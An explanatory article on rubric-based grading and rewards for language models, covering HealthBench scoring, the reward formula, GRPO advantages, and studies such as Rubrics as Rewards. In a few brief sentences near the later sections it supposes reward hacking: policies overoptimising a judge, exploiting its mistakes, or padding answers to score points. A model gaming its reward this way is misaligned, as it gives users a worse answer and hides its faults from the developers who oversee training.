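With a rubric, experts decide in advance what a good answer to a particular request should contain and how much each item counts, and a judge then checks the answer item by item. GDPval's graders instead ranked finished work and explained their choice afterwards. Anthropic's Constitutional AI also relied on written criteria, but its judge applied a broad principle to the whole answer. In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, which uses rubrics to test how well models answer health questions. Developers have since used similar rubrics as the reward in training.

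### How HealthBench marks an answer

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different criteria, and 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries helped make it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Some conversations came from language models and others from people trying to make a model fail. Each ends with a user's message, to which the model under test must reply.

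Physicians wrote a separate list of criteria for each conversation. A criterion can name facts that a reply must include or technical jargon that it should avoid, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). The news site TechRound reports that each criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if it describes a fault. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then checks whether the reply meets each criterion. *TheraAgent* (2026), a paper on an AI system that plans medical treatment, explains that the reply's score is the points it earned divided by the most it could have earned, and that a model's result is its average score over all the conversations.

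OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians' marking about as often as the physicians agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 5 percentage points less often than they agreed with each other. HealthBench's grader probably did better because its question is narrower. It is easier to decide whether a reply tells the user to call an ambulance than which of two legal memos is better. But the comparison tests only the marking, not the choice of criteria. Two physicians could agree on whether a reply meets every criterion and still have written different lists for the same patient.

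Scores depend heavily on the choice of criteria. In a chart of seven models that OpenAI published in 2025, its o3 model led with 59.8% and GPT-4o came last with 32.0%. On HealthBench Hard, a set of harder conversations, o3 scored 31.6% and GPT-4o scored zero. On HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that at least two physicians had validated, all seven models scored between 82.6% and 92.8%. A score is therefore useful only for comparing models on the same lists of criteria, and a score of 60% does not mean that 60% of a model's replies are safe or correct.

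Physicians also wrote their own replies, which scored lower than those of the newest models. The Decoder reports that in September 2024 physicians could still improve older models' replies by editing them, but by April 2025 GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the physicians on their own. The rubric may partly explain this, because a long reply that covers many points has more chances to meet a criterion, while a physician writing to a worried patient may leave things out on purpose.

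OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a later evaluation that did not depend on adding up points. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI, wrote replies to representative health conversations. Other physicians then compared these replies with those of several models, considering qualities such as accuracy, communication and completeness. They rated the replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model then available to free users, above those written by physicians.

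In April 2026 OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, which tests how well a model helps clinicians. Its tasks cover advice on patient care, writing and documentation, and medical research, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*. When ChatGPT for Clinicians launched, running GPT-5.4, it scored 59.0 and physicians scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenAI still runs the original HealthBench on new models. The change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that the company corrected the model's HealthBench scores in September, 19 days after publishing them, because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

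### The reward formula

A list of weighted criteria can replace a reward model in training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, give the usual formula:

reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of the positive weights

Suppose a man who takes a blood thinner asks whether he can use ibuprofen for a headache. The combination can cause bleeding, so the rubric might be:

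- The answer warns him about the risk of bleeding (weight 5).
- The answer tells him to ask a pharmacist or doctor about another painkiller (weight 3).
- The answer tells him how much ibuprofen to take (weight −4).

An answer that warns him but also gives a dose meets the first criterion and the third, which describes a fault, so its reward is (5 − 4)/(5 + 3), or 1/8. An answer that warns him and refers him to a pharmacist, without giving a dose, gets 8/8, or 1. One with nothing relevant gets 0, and one that only gives a dose gets −4/8, or −0.5.

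The formula leaves negative weights out of the denominator so that a perfect answer always scores 1. If it divided by the sum of all three weights, which is 4, the perfect answer would score 2. If a rubric's penalties added up to as much as its positive weights, the sum of all its weights would be zero and the score would be undefined.

Checking a sum against an answer key is the simplest case of this formula, with one criterion of weight 1. Rubrics can also add criteria to such checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes training in which a mathematical solution loses reward for spurious steps even if its final answer is correct.

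### How GRPO turns scores into training

Developers usually pair rubric rewards with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. An answer's reward needs to be compared with the policy's usual score on that prompt, since 0.4 may be excellent for a hard question but poor for an easy one. Some older methods train a second model to predict the usual score. GRPO instead has the policy answer the prompt several times and uses the group's average.

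The policy writes, say, four answers to the question about ibuprofen, and the judge marks each one against the rubric. The training program then calculates each answer's advantage, which measures how far it is above or below the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

With the four answers described above, the average reward is 0.16 and the standard deviation is 0.54.

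| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Warns him and refers him to a pharmacist | 1 | +1.56 |
| Warns him but gives a dose | 0.125 | −0.06 |
| Says nothing relevant | 0 | −0.29 |
| Only gives a dose | −0.5 | −1.21 |

Finally, the program adjusts the policy to make each word of an answer more likely in its context if the answer's advantage is positive, and less likely if the advantage is negative. It limits the size of each adjustment, then repeats the process with new prompts and answers.

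An answer's advantage depends only on how its score compares with the others in its group. If the policy had written the second answer, the third, and two that only gave a dose, the average score would have been −0.22, and the answer that warns him but gives a dose would have got an advantage of +1.21. Early in training, GRPO can therefore reinforce a bad answer because the others are worse. Once the policy writes better answers, the same answer gets a negative advantage.

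Some developers rewrite each penalty as a positive criterion, such as "the answer does not give a dose", with a weight of 4. The four rewards then become 1, 0.42, 0.33 and 0, and an answer that says nothing now earns a third of the total points because it avoids a mistake. But the new rewards are a stretched and shifted version of the old ones, so the advantages are exactly the same once the program subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation.

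### Rubrics as Rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI, is a much-cited test of rubric rewards. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical prompts and, in a separate run, on about 20,000 science prompts. Every prompt needed a rubric, and paying experts to write 40,000 would have been expensive, so they had OpenAI models write them from reference answers already in the data. The rubrics had seven or eight criteria on average. GPT-4o-mini judged 16 answers to each prompt. Marking every criterion separately takes about 120 verdicts per prompt, or 2.4 million for one pass through the medical data, far more than people could supply.

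Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of using a rubric. In the explicit method, the judge marks each criterion separately and a formula with fixed weights combines the marks. In the implicit method, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10. The implicit method did better overall, and the researchers say that fixed weights can be brittle. However, the single score doesn't show which criteria an answer failed.

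The main baseline was a judge that scored answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The implicit method beat it by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions. The HealthBench gain is less certain because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the final answers. GPQA-Diamond does not have this problem because each question has one correct option.

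Another experiment separates the effect of the rubric from the effect of the reference answer. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, for which physicians had already written rubrics, and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
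| AI-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone raised the score by about 8 points, as did a rubric alone. Using both raised it by 12. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method was significantly better than scoring against a reference answer, but the two scores differ by only 0.3 points.

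AI-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians' rubrics when the model had a good reference answer to work from, even though the physicians' rubrics might have had an advantage because physicians also wrote the rubrics for the test prompts. The AI-written rubrics still depend on the expertise in the reference answers. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

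Rubrics also help weak judges. The researchers altered answers that practitioners had approved, then checked whether judges of different sizes scored the original above the altered version. The rubric improved every judge's accuracy, and the smallest judges gained most. Deciding whether an answer mentions a particular risk is easier than judging the whole answer, and a small model can often manage the easier task.

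### Criteria that make a judge worse

A badly written rubric can be worse than none. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, a 2026 study from Meta, Shen, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge pairs of answers with several kinds of rubric, each written by a language model. The pairs came from JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is correct, and from about 10,000 human preferences in Chatbot Arena.

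| Rubric | Right on JudgeBench | Agrees with people on Arena pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Refined by Shen and colleagues' method | 73.3% | 73.7% |

When GPT-4o judged answers using rubrics written from the prompt alone, its accuracy on JudgeBench fell below the 50% expected from random guessing. A model that has seen only the question tends to list obvious qualities that most answers share. Showing the model sample answers before it wrote the rubric fixed this on JudgeBench, but GPT-4o still matched people's preferences slightly less often than it did without a rubric.

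Shen and colleagues' method starts with eight sample answers from strong models. If more than two of them meet a criterion, a model splits it into more specific ones, since a criterion that most answers meet does little to distinguish them. For example, "shows sympathy" in a condolence letter might become "mentions something particular about the father" and "does not tell the reader how to feel". The method then discards criteria that overlap with others or favor worse answers, and it stops once it has rejected more than 15 proposals. The average rubric on JudgeBench grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

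Overlap matters because repeated criteria look like extra evidence. Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong verdict is at most exp(−S²/2V), where S is the combined signal from the criteria and V is the variance of their combined noise. In the simplest case, m criteria have equal weight, equal signal and equal noise, and their errors have a correlation of ρ (rho) with each other. They are then worth as much as

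m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent criteria. Twenty criteria with no correlation are worth 20. With a correlation of 0.1 they are worth about 7, and with a correlation of 0.5 fewer than 2. Overlap also changes the weights without anyone deciding to. If "warm", "kind" and "sympathetic" each earn 2 points, warmth counts for 6. Shen and colleagues therefore adjust the weights so that correlated criteria share their influence, which worked better than equal weights or weights that a model chose.

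The method identifies criteria that reward worse answers by comparing answers from GPT-4o with answers from the much weaker Llama 3 8B, and discards any criterion that scores Llama's answers higher. This shortcut is reasonable for mathematics but riskier for a condolence letter, because the weaker model may write more plainly, and some readers prefer that. Filtering on the assumption that the stronger model is always better would discard the criterion "uses plain words" along with the criteria that are actually wrong.

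The refined rubrics also made better training rewards. When Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on prompts from real users, its reward rose by up to 160%, compared with 10–20% for earlier kinds of rubric. The trained models also improved on HealthBench Hard and on BiGGen Bench, another test of open-ended answers. These improvements are stronger evidence than the rise in reward, because overoptimisation also raises reward.

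### When good answers get the same score

Even a sensible rubric may fail to distinguish between a policy's answers. If the criteria are yes-or-no, two answers that meet the same ones get the same reward, however much they differ otherwise. As the policy improves, more of its answers meet every criterion and therefore get the same reward.

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all the rewards are equal, because every advantage is zero. Partial ties are also a problem. Zhang and colleagues give the example of eight answers, six of which score 0.8, one 0.6 and one zero. Fifteen of the 28 possible pairs are tied. GRPO can train the policy to avoid the two worst answers, but not to prefer the best of the other six.

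One remedy is to have the judge rate each criterion from 0 to 10. Zhang and colleagues tried this with two small policies, two judges and four tests of medical and scientific answers. Ratings left fewer tied pairs than yes-or-no verdicts in every setting and produced a better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons. Seven of those 10 came from the eight comparisons with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B. Ratings did better in only three of the eight with the weaker judge, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, perhaps because that judge's finer distinctions were often wrong. Many of the gains were no bigger than the variation between repeated runs.

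Another remedy is to keep the rubric but compare answers in pairs. The judge sees two answers side by side and decides which meets the criteria better, and an answer's reward could be the share of the others that it beats. The better of two bad answers still wins, which is the usual objection to comparisons, but this matters little here because GRPO ignores the group's overall level anyway. The method doesn't have to require more verdicts, either. Sixteen answers make 120 pairs, so comparing all of them takes about as many verdicts as marking each answer on seven or eight criteria, or twice as many if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

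In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a version of this idea to train its Kimi K2 model on open-ended tasks. The model judged its own answers, comparing them in pairs against rubrics. This approach needs no separate judge, and the model can get better at judging as it gets better at answering. But it has the same blind spots in both roles, and a rubric helps only with the faults that someone thought to list.

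### Whether a more accurate judge trains a better model

Zhang and colleagues found that a less accurate judge can produce a better policy. They measured accuracy against the majority vote of three larger models on whether an answer met each criterion. GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate in all four of their medical and scientific settings when it gave ratings than when it answered yes or no, yet the ratings led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons. For GRPO, a judge that puts similar answers in roughly the right order can be more useful than one that classifies them correctly but gives them all the same score.

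Judge accuracy still matters. In the same experiments, using GPT-OSS-20B as the judge produced a better policy than using the much smaller Qwen judge in 15 of 16 comparisons. Shen and colleagues' rubrics improved both the judge and the policies trained on its scores. The exceptions, where greater accuracy does not lead to a better policy, appear when the developer keeps the same judge and changes only how it reports its verdicts. In Google's earlier experiment with summaries, the less accurate of two reward models similarly led to the policy that raters preferred.

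None of this directly shows what happens when a judge agrees better with people. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy against a vote among three AI models, one of which, GPT-OSS-120B, also graded the final policies. The policies in their main experiments had fewer than 2 billion parameters. A larger policy may be better at finding and exploiting a judge's mistakes, in which case the judge's accuracy would matter more.

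The order in which the judge writes its verdict and explanation also affected training. Zhang and colleagues got their best policies in 12 of 16 settings when the judge gave its verdict first and explained it afterwards. Developers often ask for the explanation first, hoping that reasoning will improve the verdict, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken explanation and then stick to it. That would account for the advantage over explaining first, but not for the advantage over giving no explanation. A model writes from left to right, so a later explanation cannot change the verdict. The advantage over giving no explanation must therefore come from the wording of the instructions, from any hidden reasoning, or from chance.

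### What a list leaves out, and who sets the weights

If an answer scores 1/8, a developer can look up which criteria it failed. A physician can object that a criterion is out of date, and the developer can correct it. Nobody can inspect or correct a rater's click or a reward model's single score this way. Grading each criterion separately also makes verdicts less vague, since a judge deciding whether a reply mentions bleeding is less easily swayed by a confident tone.

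The judge's marks on the separate criteria are more useful than its written explanations, because people can check each mark against the answer. The explanations are less reliable evidence of the judge's reasons, since one written after the verdict may have been made up to justify it.

Choosing the weights can be harder than choosing the criteria. One of Gunjal and colleagues' published rubrics is for grading answers to a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm. The rubric has two essential criteria, using the formula and recommending about 150. Three others are important, one is optional, and one is a pitfall, which concerns failing to mention the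 risk of overcorrection. The explicit method gives each essential criterion a weight of 1.0, each important one 0.7, the optional one 0.3 and the pitfall 0.9, for a total of 5.3 points.

Suppose one answer applies the formula, uses the patient's test results correctly, and recommends all 780 units at once. It earns 1.0 for the formula and 0.7 for the test results, so its reward is 1.7/5.3, or 0.32. Another answer recommends 150 units and gives no reasons. It earns 1.0, for a reward of 0.19. The answer with five times the recommended dose scores higher because the dose is only one of seven items. A judge using the implicit method could recognise that the overdose outweighs everything else, which may be one reason that method worked better.

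Weights may matter less on average than this example suggests. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the judge's labels marking criteria as essential or optional, the trained policy scored 38.8% on HealthBench, compared with 37.2% with the labels. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so the additional criteria helped more than the labels did. But a few dangerous answers may barely change an average over a thousand conversations, and a medical chatbot's developers have to care about those answers. They could make some criteria mandatory, so that an answer with a dangerous dose gets no reward even if it meets other criteria.

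A rubric rewards only the qualities it lists. A rubric for a condolence letter might require the father's name, an offer of help and no more than a page of text. A letter can meet all three criteria and still sound as if a company had sent it. A rater comparing two letters can notice this and prefer the other one, even without being able to say what is wrong. Training a policy hard on the rubric gives it no incentive to avoid this fault, and the policy may develop new faults if mentioning everything is the safest way to score points.

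General criteria make such gaps more likely. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) criticises earlier tests of AI in mental health for leaving out most of the conversations people have, because they concentrated on emergencies and used "broad, predefined criteria". OpenAI worked with more than 80 licensed mental health experts on MentalHealthBench.

Someone therefore has to keep reading whole answers to find out what is missing from the lists. OpenAI says that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 sample replies, noting where a reply leaves out context or sounds too confident, and that their comments become new criteria. Even when an AI judge does all the marking, a good rubric still takes a lot of time from the people who decide what belongs on it.
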